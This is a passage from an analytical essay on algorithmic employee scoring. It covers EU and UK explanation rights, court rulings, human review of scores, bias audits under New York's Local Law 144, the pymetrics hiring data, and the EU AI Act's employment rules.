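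In the appeal rulings, the court held that the right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading, partly because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and points out that the Austrian data-protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. The Dutch reading leaves a large gap, because an employer could try to avoid explaining a score by adding a real but brief human decision at the end.

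### Two rulings from the EU Court of Justice

In December 2023, eight months later, the EU's highest court narrowed that gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's probability of repaying a loan, and a bank refused her one. SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had weighted her data, and argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency could say it had made no decision, and the bank would lack the information to explain the score.

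Employers that buy scores from a vendor are in a similar position to the bank. If managers nearly always dismiss the people whom a vendor's software scores lowest, the vendor's calculation could count as the decision. The invented firm runs its own network, but the same reasoning seems to apply. Its panel never looks at managers outside the top 50, so the score alone determines the outcome for someone in 60th place. If the panel read all 500 files and often departed from the ranking, the firm would have a much stronger argument that people made the decision. Both examples extend a ruling about credit to employment, and an employer could dispute them.

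In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation she could understand of which of her personal data the agency had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough. It might be acceptable to tell her how much different data would have changed the result, which is similar to re-running the network with one departure instead of three.

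The court ruled that a company cannot simply refuse to disclose information by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right and decides how much she may see. This is a sensible compromise for employee scores as well, though it only helps people willing to take the dispute that far.

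These rulings do not require an employer to show that a score is accurate or fair. They help someone find a wrong turnover figure, but are much less useful for challenging a label that measures management badly. The EU's AI Act includes a separate right to an explanation, which a later section covers.

### Whether the GDPR is about to change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the GDPR. The most important change for workers was to Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. For example, a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

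This change now looks less likely. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' first compromise draft left it out. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they also rejected a narrower definition of personal data. Under that definition, a vendor that received staff records with codes instead of names might have argued that the records were not personal data when it held them, and that Article 15 did not apply to it.

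The right of access is less secure. *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Arendt, describes a provision that would let companies refuse excessive requests or charge for them. The Commission wanted the provision to cover people who abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. An employer could try to use it against an employee who requests her file to prepare a challenge to her dismissal. White's summary of the October position does not mention access requests. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study from the European Trade Union Institute, a research centre linked to Europe's unions, which concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens the data rights of all workers in the EU.

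None of these changes is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree on its position in February, after which it has to negotiate with the member states. Until the changes become law, both articles and the two EU court rulings still apply.

### Call centres that score every conversation

Pannini and Benassi's research on British call centres shows how opacity affects people who have not gone to court. In November 2025 they surveyed more than 700 workers, and they also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 per cent of respondents said their employer constantly recorded their voices. Such recording typically includes "sentiment analysis", software that rates the emotional tone of a call.

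Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but the software can analyse all of them. This should make the average score less dependent on a few bad conversations, and managers can use the results to see what training people need. But Pannini and Benassi report that some workers' scores dropped after the software was introduced and that nobody could tell them why. Managers and the software's developers typically said that it analysed only the technical content of a call. Many union representatives doubted this and suspected that accents affected the scores and that the software put neurodivergent employees at a disadvantage.

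The researchers did not test the software for this, so it remains a suspicion. Workers who cannot see the criteria cannot confirm or dismiss it. According to the union representatives, sentiment measures can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40 per cent, which would be £120 on a monthly bonus of £300.

In some of the call centres, workers can ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, but in others this is difficult. People felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score more easily and a manager could correct mistakes. This comparison is based on interviews, and employers who allow appeals may also treat people better in other ways. An appeal may achieve little if the reviewer is poorly informed, and Pannini and Benassi found that many managers had a limited understanding of how the software reached its results.

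Mim and Taer (2026), in *Why Black Box AI Performance Reviews Undermine Procedural Justice Over Time*, argue that an employee who gets one puzzling rating wonders about that rating, but after several she concludes that the whole procedure is unfair. They have not tested this theory, but it fits the call-centre interviews, and a firm could test it cheaply by asking the same staff about fairness after each round of scoring.

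British workers have weaker protection than the EU rulings would give them. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally permits solely automated decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them contest the result. The stricter rules still apply to especially sensitive data, such as health records.

### Employers' objections to disclosure

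Employers worry that people will game a score once they know how it works. Scoring is usually annual, so people can use an explanation of this year's score to raise next year's. If managers learn that message volume counts, some will send pointless messages. How much harm this does depends on the input. A manager who learns that turnover counts and starts treating her staff better has improved her score in the way the firm wants. If disclosing an input would ruin it, the input was often a poor measure already.

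Secrecy also doesn't stop people from gaming the criteria if they hear about them from a friend in the personnel department. The objection that disclosure enables gaming is strongest for fraud detection, where someone who knows the exact threshold can stay just below it. Even there, the Amsterdam court required disclosure of the main factors and their overall weights. A firm could disclose these and keep the threshold secret, but it has little reason to hide the threshold for promotion.

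Employees rarely need a vendor's source code to understand or contest their scores. The manager in 60th place needs her turnover figure and a rough idea of how it affected her ranking. Vendors say that disclosure would give their work to competitors, but neither of these would help a rival build the product. A proper check does sometimes require the code, as it did in Houston. The judge there wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact, and he did not order SAS to reveal anything. An employer can therefore respect a vendor's trade secrets by not using the product to decide who keeps a job.

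I find the objection about colleagues' privacy the hardest to answer. A manager's rank depends on 499 other people's scores, and her survey rating comes from eight people who answered in confidence. Under the GDPR, the right to a copy of one's data must not harm the rights of others. Removing names solves part of the problem. According to LatestLaws, the district court told Ola to give drivers anonymised versions of their ratings. That works well for a driver who has carried hundreds of strangers, but a manager with a team of eight may recognise who wrote a harsh comment from one turn of phrase.

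The firm could give a manager her team's average and withhold individual answers, as the high-tech company in Hoffman and Tadelis's study did. To let her compare herself with other managers, it could publish the distribution of scores without names and have an independent reviewer check the ranking against the full records. If the case depends on a comment that accuses her of bullying, the reviewer could tell her what the accusation is about without showing her the words. She would have to answer the accusation without knowing exactly what it says, which is a real disadvantage. This is easier to accept when the score affects a promotion than when it could lead to her dismissal. A firm that wants to dismiss someone for bullying should investigate the accusation directly instead of relying on a score.

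## Whether human review and audits catch errors

An appeal starts only when an employee suspects a problem with her score, and many never do. Employers therefore often promise two checks that do not depend on complaints. In a human review, a manager or panel examines the score before it has consequences. In an audit, a specialist tests the whole system, typically once a year.

Some systems have run without any review. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* recalls a Bloomberg report from 2021 that Amazon delivery drivers got automated dismissal emails with no manager involved. Most employers say that people decide, as 90 per cent did in the Eurobarometer poll of smaller European companies. But a reviewer can do harm as well as good. Suppose a model is wrong about a share e of the people it scores. The reviewer corrects a share c of those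 mistakes, and also spoils a share s of the scores that were right. After the review, the share of mistakes is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s.

Human review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong scores than she makes wrong herself. If the model is wrong about 20 per cent of people, there are four correct scores for every wrong one, so the percentage of wrong scores she corrects must be more than four times the percentage of correct scores she makes wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40 per cent of the model's mistakes therefore increases the total number of errors if she also makes more than 10 per cent of the correct scores wrong.

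A reviewer who approves every score has a c and s of zero, so the review has no effect on accuracy. A reviewer who changes scores for reasons unrelated to their accuracy has roughly equal c and s, and makes a fairly accurate model's scores less accurate overall. Experiments suggest that managers and HR staff do some of both.

### Managers who overrule bad news

*Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell* (2026), by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys, examines what managers do with a score they are free to ignore. In their experiment, 242 experienced managers evaluated a fictional employee with the help of an algorithm that rated the employee's customer relationships. The researchers randomly set the algorithm's recommended rating to high or low, and also varied how much control managers had over the algorithm. Some managers could change nothing, others could adjust the final rating, and a third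 group could change the weight the algorithm gave each part of the customer feedback.

In an experiment, about 60 per cent of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, and about 42 per cent when it recommended a low one. According to UNSW BusinessThink, managers who avoided the low rating tended to worry about their relationship with the employee and did not seem to have found a technical fault in the algorithm. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, a conference abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the experiment, gives the same motive.

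In practice, some of these managers would help people whom the model had underrated, such as the manager in 60th place with the wrong turnover figure. But they would do so to stay on good terms with her. Someone with an equally wrong score and a less friendly boss would get no help, and a score that was too high would be more likely to be accepted. The employee in the experiment was imaginary, so nobody had a real relationship to protect, and the difference could well be larger at work.

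Managers were more willing to use a low rating when they could adjust the calculation, but not when they could adjust the final rating. Of those who could adjust the calculation, 63 per cent used the low rating. The researchers think these managers felt they understood how the algorithm worked, since neither the time they spent on it nor their sense of autonomy explained the change. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 40 managers, and the margin of error for the 63 per cent is about 15 percentage points either way.

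Managers' willingness to use a score also doesn't show that the score is accurate. A manager who can change the weights can keep changing them until they like the result. If every boss in the invented firm sets different weights, the firm no longer has the single rule that made the network consistent and easy to test. It would be safer to let reviewers correct a wrong input and rerun the network with the same weights.

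UNSW BusinessThink suggests adding calibration committees, in which senior managers compare and adjust ratings across teams. These may curb generous ratings, but they do not guarantee that bias is removed. The retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied held such meetings every year, and women still had lower ratings for potential than men afterward.

### Reviewers who trust the machine

In Barrett's (2025) master's thesis, *Human vs. Machine*, 50 HR professionals rated how rational, objective and fair a biased promotion recommendation was. The recommendation came from either an AI or a person. They endorsed it significantly more when it came from the AI, and those who did so were also more likely to say outright that AI is superior in promotion decisions.

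Fifty people is a small sample for comparing two groups, and the participants rated a recommendation but did not have to act on it. Still, the result is compatible with the Australian one. Barrett's participants were judging a stranger's promotion and had no relationship to protect, while the managers in the other experiment were rating someone they were supposed to work with. If this explains the difference, line managers will tend to soften unwelcome scores and distant HR departments will tend to approve them, so moving the review from one to the other would mostly replace one kind of error with another.

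Overruling a test can lead to worse hiring decisions. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied employers that had introduced a job test for applicants but let managers make exceptions to its recommendations. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires, judged by how long people stayed in the job. If they had made these exceptions because they knew something that the test missed, the people they chose should have done at least as well as other hires.

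That result applies only partly to promotion. A recruiter may have met an applicant once, while a boss has watched a subordinate for years and may know that last year's poor figures were due to a cancelled project. Benson and colleagues' simulation also suggested that even biased supervisors have useful information. A reviewer probably adds more when she knows facts that the model lacks than when she has only an impression.

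Other research on hiring is mixed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bursell and Roumbanis in which people made more discriminatory judgements with an algorithm's recommendations than without them. It also cites work by Fabris and others in which 18 to 31 per cent of applicants ranked in the bottom half could still reach the shortlist, so reviewers do not always follow a ranking.

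An employer can reduce both problems at little cost. Reviewers can write down their own assessment before they see the score, then give a factual reason for any change. The firm can count how often each reviewer raises and lowers scores. Humphreys recommends this kind of monitoring because a firm that only records whether managers use the tool will not notice that they ignore it whenever the rating is low.

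### Sberbank's "inefficient" employees

In November 2025 German Gref, chief executive of Sberbank, Russia's largest lender, described AI-led dismissals to President Vladimir Putin at a conference. According to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Using AI to Cut 20% of Staff by End of 2025* (2025), he said the bank had used a "multi-agent" system, in which several AI programs work together, and would finish the cuts by 1 January.

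The size of the cuts is unclear. Gref spoke of cutting "20% of the staff we analyzed and identified as inefficient", but the newspaper wrote that the bank would lay off 20 per cent of its employees. The headcount figures suggest that the cuts were smaller than a fifth of the workforce. Sberbank had 308,092 full-time employees at the end of 2024 and 294,578 on 30 September 2025, a fall of 13,514, or 4.4 per cent. A fifth of the workforce would have been about 61,600 people, so the bank would have had to shed another 48,000 in three months. Headcount also depends on recruitment and ordinary departures, so the fall doesn't measure how many people the AI picked out.

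Gref added that the bank was closing inefficient projects as well as cutting inefficient employees' jobs. That makes it hard to tell people who worked badly from people who worked well on something the bank no longer wanted. Putin objected that "there are no inefficient employees, only employees you have managed poorly". This is too sweeping, but as with the grocery manager whose stores had seasonal turnover, a low figure for one person may have a cause elsewhere in the company.

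In the remarks The Moscow Times quotes, Gref did not say how the system recognised inefficiency, how often it was wrong, or whether anyone checked its findings before the bank acted on them. Its method and error rate would matter a great deal even if the system were fairly accurate.

### How 80 per cent accuracy produces 1,800 wrong flags

In a hypothetical example that does not use Sberbank's figures, an employer has 10,000 workers, of whom 10 per cent are inefficient by some agreed standard. Its model correctly classifies 80 per cent of the inefficient workers and 80 per cent of the efficient ones.

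The model flags 800 of the 1,000 inefficient workers and 1,800 (20 per cent) of the 9,000 efficient ones, so 69 per cent of the 2,600 people it flags are efficient. Although it classifies 80 per cent of all workers correctly, it is wrong about most of those whose jobs are at risk, because efficient workers are so much more numerous. For most of its flags to be correct while it still caught the same 800 inefficient workers, it would have to clear more than 91 per cent of the efficient ones.

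What happens next depends on the review:

| How reviewers treat the 2,600 flags | Inefficient workers dismissed | Efficient workers dismissed | Share of dismissals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 800 | 1,800 | 69% |
| They approve 95% of flags, whatever the evidence | 760 | 1,710 | 69% |
| They use the same faulty records, keep 90% of correct flags and clear 30% of wrong ones | 720 | 1,260 | 64% |
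| They judge each case from fresh evidence and are right 80% of the time | 640 | 360 | 36% |

When reviewers approve the model's decisions almost automatically, the proportion of wrong dismissals doesn't change. Careful reviewers who read the same records as the model do only slightly better, since a missing project or an absence recorded by mistake misleads them too. The proportion falls much further when reviewers have new evidence, but more than a third of the dismissals are still wrong, even though the model and the reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time.

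Gathering fresh evidence also takes time. If each case needs three hours of interviews and reading, 2,600 cases take 7,800 hours, or more than four people's work for a year. An employer that bought the model to save money will be tempted to settle for something closer to the second row.

Reviewers who see only flagged people can't find the 200 inefficient workers the model missed. This is tolerable in dismissals, but it does more damage in promotion, where the invented firm's panel can't add the manager ranked 60th to the list. The firm could also have the panel read a random sample of files from below the cut-off. If the panel often found people there whom it would have promoted, the list would be too narrow.

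### Two kinds of audit

Reviewers see one case at a time, so they would rarely notice that a model gives women slightly lower scores. An audit can find that, but audits differ in what they test.

A bias audit compares how groups fare. The auditor sorts people by sex, ethnicity or another characteristic and divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. This gives the impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule compares with 0.8. A careful auditor also checks whether chance could explain the gap. For selection rates a and b in groups of n and m people, with a combined rate p, the usual test statistic is

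z = (a − b) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m)],

and a value of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. In the invented firm, 12 per cent of 300 men and 7 per cent of 200 women made the top 50. The impact ratio is 0.58, but z is only 1.83, so an auditor who required both conditions would not report adverse impact.

A validation study tests whether people with higher scores do better work. The firm analyses what the senior job involves and chooses a measure of success, such as an outside assessment two years after promotion. It records the scores, withholds them from the assessors and later calculates how strongly they correlate with the assessments. This takes years and requires a measure of success that the firm trusts. The study also covers only people who got the job, whose scores are all high, and this usually makes the correlation weaker than it would be among all candidates. With only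 fifty promoted managers, the result would also be imprecise. If the firm found a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.53.

A clean bias audit is not evidence that a firm's scores are accurate. If the invented firm replaced its network with a random number generator, the list would on average contain men and women in proportion to their numbers, so the generator would do well in a bias audit but be useless for finding good managers. A tool with high validity can also do badly in an audit, because it may select far more men than women if men have had more of the experience that the job requires.

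Some auditors look at more than the ratios. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) divides an audit into an analysis of group differences, a check on governance and a risk assessment, because mathematical measures alone miss some of the harm. The governance check and risk assessment could show who is responsible for the tool and what happens when it fails, but they do not replace a validation study.

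### New York's bias-audit law

New York City has required audits the longest. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, but not for dismissal. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex and ethnicity, publish a summary on its website, and tell candidates or employees that it uses the tool. The law does not require testing for differences by age or disability. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, unless other discrimination law prevents it.

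New York City's AI hiring law applies only if a tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this covers employers who rely on the output alone, weigh it more heavily than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached. An employer whose panel gives the score the same weight as an interview can therefore conclude that it needs no audit. The promise of human review exempts the employer from the audit, even though that review may do little in practice.

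For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job applicant might. The searches and follow-up emails to the employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 26 employers that answered a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check this, so nobody can calculate how many employers break the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

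The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because the law does not protect a company that publishes one from discrimination claims based on it. A discrimination case can cost much more than the highest penalty for breaking Local Law 144, which is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation.

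In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. Most showed no sign of a violation of the four-fifths rule, but many people's sex or ethnicity was missing from the data. Once the researchers allowed for this, they found that the tools could often have violated the rule.

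Missing data can change whether a tool passes an audit. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8, and the tool just passes. Suppose the data also include 20 people who did not state their sex, none of whom the tool selected. If all 20 were women, the true rate for women would be 40 of 120, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. If all 20 were men, the ratio would rise to 0.96.

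For tools that give scores, the law instead compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this test cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. In the invented firm, 150 of the 300 men and 100 of the 200 women could score above the median, giving a perfect ratio of 1, while all 50 managers on the promotion list were men. A firm that promotes the top-scoring tenth should compare the share of each group that scores in that tenth.

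*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision. If managers overrule low scores for people they like, promotions may be biased even when the scores are balanced. An auditor could check whether managers had made the gap smaller or larger by calculating the ratio for both the scores and the final decisions.

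*Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked under New York City's Local Law 144, and concludes that the law failed to create an effective system of auditing. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

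The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, so enforcement may improve. But it declined to investigate why it gets so few complaints, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller found.

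New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect municipal employees in hiring and in their daily work. The study must include any feedback received from employees about the tools. The report is due three months after the study ends, but the law sets no deadline for the study itself.

### Four million job applications

Under Local Law 144, employers that use the same vendor's tool may pool their data for an audit. Bommasani and colleagues show what pooling can hide, using records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games measuring traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics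 database, so applicants were judged against the employer's opinion of its own staff.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. The researchers then tested each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their ethnicity. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3 per cent. Those positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black people. If the models had recommended every group in those positions at the highest group's rate, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320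 from Asian people.

Pooling departments can hide even larger gaps. Suppose one department promotes 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women, and another promotes 10 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. In each department, the ratio of the lower promotion rate to the higher is 0.33. Together they promote 40 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1.

The result is more troubling because pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. This may be because a model with balanced results in the vendor's test data can become unbalanced when different people apply. About 60 per cent of applicants did not state their ethnicity, so the researchers think the true adverse impact is greater. They had no measure of how well any applicant would have done the job, so they can't tell whether the models were valid or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

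Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately. This is often impractical for promotions inside one firm. Suppose the invented firm has ten departments, each with 30 male and 20 female managers, and promotes five people from each. An even-handed list would include two women per department. If a department promotes one woman and four men, the women's promotion rate is only 0.38 times the men's, but this will often happen by chance. The firm would do better to group similar jobs and combine several years of data. It should also publish the separate figures, so that the combined ones don't hide a pattern like the one in the two departments above.

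The researchers also followed individuals across employers, which no single employer's audit can do. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4 per cent all ten times, more than independent decisions would produce. This is partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days and some employers shared exactly the same model. Kline and others sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as independent decisions would produce.

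If several employers in an industry buy their scores from the same vendor, an employee who loses her job over a low score may be scored by the same model when she applies elsewhere. This weakens an argument for scoring, which is that someone misjudged by one employer can try another.

### Limits that employers set themselves

Employers can also restrict scoring through internal rules. The American bank JPMorgan does not let a chatbot assign performance scores. *Null Compliance* describes a company that said it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York, to comply with Local Law 144.

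A rule against using a hiring tool in one city is easier to check than a ban on chatbot scores, because the company can show an inspector that it has switched the tool off there. The ban depends partly on what managers do in private, since a chatbot's draft review can still influence the rating. It still has some value, because the manager has to sign and defend the rating. To find out whether managers still rate independently under the ban, the bank would have to compare ratings by those who had read a chatbot's draft with ratings by those who had not.

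A ban on a particular use of the score may work better than a general promise of human oversight. "Nobody may use the score in a dismissal" is easier to enforce than "a manager will consider the score carefully", because a single dismissal file that cites the score is proof of a violation. In the example of the 2,600 flags, the ban would also have prevented every wrong dismissal, though the employer would have had to find the 800 inefficient workers by other means.

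### Testing the safeguards with planted errors

A firm can test its human reviewers by planting errors in old appraisal files. For example, it could take 400 files that someone has already checked and put a mistake into 200 of them, such as counting retirements as departures or replacing a blank cell with a zero. It would then recalculate the scores and ask reviewers to approve or change them. Since the files are old, nobody's career would be at risk. The firm would know which scores were wrong, so it could measure what share of the errors reviewers corrected and what share of the correct scores they made wrong.

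Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would see the score first, and the other half would record their own assessment before seeing it. With 100 planted errors in each half, the firm would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent in the share of errors caught. It could also tell some reviewers that the employee was a close colleague, to see whether they became more lenient.

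Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant, and reviewers who share the model's biases would not notice a biased label. To detect biased labels, the firm would have to follow real promotions. It would keep the original scores, record every change reviewers made, and have outside assessors judge the promoted managers two years later. If the managers whom reviewers had added to the list did better than those selected on their scores alone, the reviewers had improved the selection.

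Researchers could test auditors in the same way. They could train two versions of a model, one of which secretly deducts points for part-time work, and hire several auditing firms to examine both without telling them which is which. If most of the firms passed the biased version, a published audit would be little evidence that a model is fair. The Comptroller's second look at 32 companies in New York came close to such a test, although nobody knew the right answer in advance. One team found at least 17 times as many potential problems as the other. The city could go further by inspecting the tools used by a random sample of employers, including those that say the law does not apply to them. It could then estimate the share of employers that break the law, which the students could not calculate from their half-hour searches.

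## Who is legally answerable for the decision

Reviews and audits can show that a score is wrong, but someone still has to answer for its consequences. Suppose the hypothetical firm bought its network from a vendor instead of training its own, and a woman ranked 60th is not promoted. She complains because she suspects that the network gives lower scores to managers who have worked part-time.

The vendor says it only supplied a score and the firm chose whom to promote. The panel says it considered the 50 managers on the list, and she was not on it. The personnel department cannot say whether part-time work counted, because the contract does not allow it to inspect the model. All three replies may be true, which leaves her with nobody to blame. Unclear accountability was the most common concern among managers in the OECD's survey.

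In both the European Union and the United States, an employer that selects people by a discriminatory method generally remains liable even if another company designed the method. It is less clear whether the person affected can prove their case, whether the vendor owes them anything, and whether anyone is liable for a score that is wrong but not discriminatory.

### Her claim in the European Union

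EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, which means using a neutral-looking criterion that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The employer can defend the criterion by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. An employee who brings a claim has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. The employee does not have to prove that anyone meant to harm them.

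The promotion rates of 12 per cent for men and 7 per cent for women would be a good start, but she may not have them. Two older rulings by the EU Court of Justice help a little. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, a Danish company paid individual supplements that employees could not make sense of, and men earned nearly 7 per cent more than women on average. The court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a fairly large group, the employer has to prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a court could consider the employer's refusal to disclose anything. Neither case involved software or promotion, but they suggest that an employer's inability to see inside its model is a poor defence.

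The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended for recruitment, for decisions on promotion, dismissal or other terms of work, for allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or for monitoring and evaluating workers. Under the Act, the company that develops the system is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer.

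| Who has the duty | What they must do | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Manage risks, check training data for bias, document the design and make human oversight possible | Regulators and the firm |
| Vendor | Supply instructions that explain the system's accuracy and limits | The firm |
| Firm | Announce the system before using it at work | Workers and their representatives |
| Firm | Disclose that the system makes or assists decisions about her | The woman |
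| Firm | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if she asks | The woman |
| Firm | Appoint competent overseers with real authority, use relevant inputs and keep logs for at least six months | Regulators, and indirectly the woman |

The Act does not entitle her to damages from the vendor. She can complain to a regulator, which can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaching these duties. The EU's new product-liability rules cover software, but they compensate only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost promotion. In practice she would sue her employer, which would then try to recover the money from the vendor.

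A firm that trains its own network, like the invented firm in earlier sections, is both provider and deployer, so it has all the duties in the table. A firm that asks a general-purpose chatbot to rate its managers can also end up in both roles, because under the Act a company that changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. A personnel manager who writes such a prompt could therefore give the firm duties it has no practical way to fulfil, such as documenting how a model it did not build was trained.

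The network's scores are almost certainly high-risk under the Act, however much the panel discusses them, because EU law defines profiling to include the automated evaluation of someone's performance at work, and a system that profiles people is never exempt. Vendors may argue that a score only helps prepare a human decision. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, points out that not all AI systems used in employment are high-risk, and the Act exempts some that perform narrow or preparatory tasks. Software that puts appraisal forms into a standard format would probably qualify, since it doesn't evaluate anyone's performance.

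A vendor that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before it sells the product, and must register the product in an EU database. The European Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement. According to Cooley, another law firm, the Parliament and the member states kept it but simplified the procedure.

### The ban on reading emotions

The AI Act prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban has applied since February 2025, and the highest fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

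The ban covers only software that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice, because the Act defines emotion recognition that way. An EU call centre may not use software to rate how cheerful an employee is from her voice. If the software rates the words in a transcript of the same call instead, the Commission's guidelines treat it as outside the ban, though it would still be high-risk if the employer used it to evaluate her. The guidelines also allow a call centre to analyse customers' voices, so an employer could score an employee by how angry her customers sounded, which might affect her pay just as much.

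Fatigue and pain do not count as emotions, so a system that checks whether a driver is falling asleep is lawful under this article. The British call centres described earlier are outside the EU, and the ban does not cover their use of sentiment analysis on British staff.

### A delay until December 2027

Employers were supposed to comply with the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amended Article 113 moves the date for employment systems to 2 December 2027. The GDPR changes discussed earlier belong to a separate part of the Digital Omnibus,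 which the EU is still negotiating.

If the firm turns the woman down in December 2026, she can therefore use equality law and the GDPR, but most of the duties in the table will not yet apply. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, so lawyers may disagree about whether she can use it before those duties apply. In the meantime, she is probably better off relying on the GDPR rulings.

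Some systems will be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Cooley adds that the exemption applies by type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy before that date can keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays materially the same. This gives vendors a reason to release products just before the deadline.

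How much this exemption matters depends on how employers and regulators treat retraining. A firm that retrains its network every year on new survey ratings changes all the network's weights, but perhaps not its design. If regulators regard that as routine, an old system could stay exempt for many years. Language-model products change more often and more thoroughly, so their exemption will probably end sooner.

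The amended Act gives employers a legal basis for using sensitive data, on matters such as ethnicity, religion and health, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. EU law gives such data special protection, so a firm that wanted to check its scores for ethnic bias could otherwise find it hard to use the data lawfully. The conditions Orrick lists include first considering less sensitive or artificial data, restricting access and deleting the data in time. Orrick also notes that the amendment does not require anyone to look for bias.

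The choice of vendor can also determine which regulator supervises an appraisal product. The EU's AI Office supervises it if the same company builds both the product and the language model it is based on. If the vendor uses another company's model, the national authority generally supervises the product.

### Stronger rights for people who work through apps

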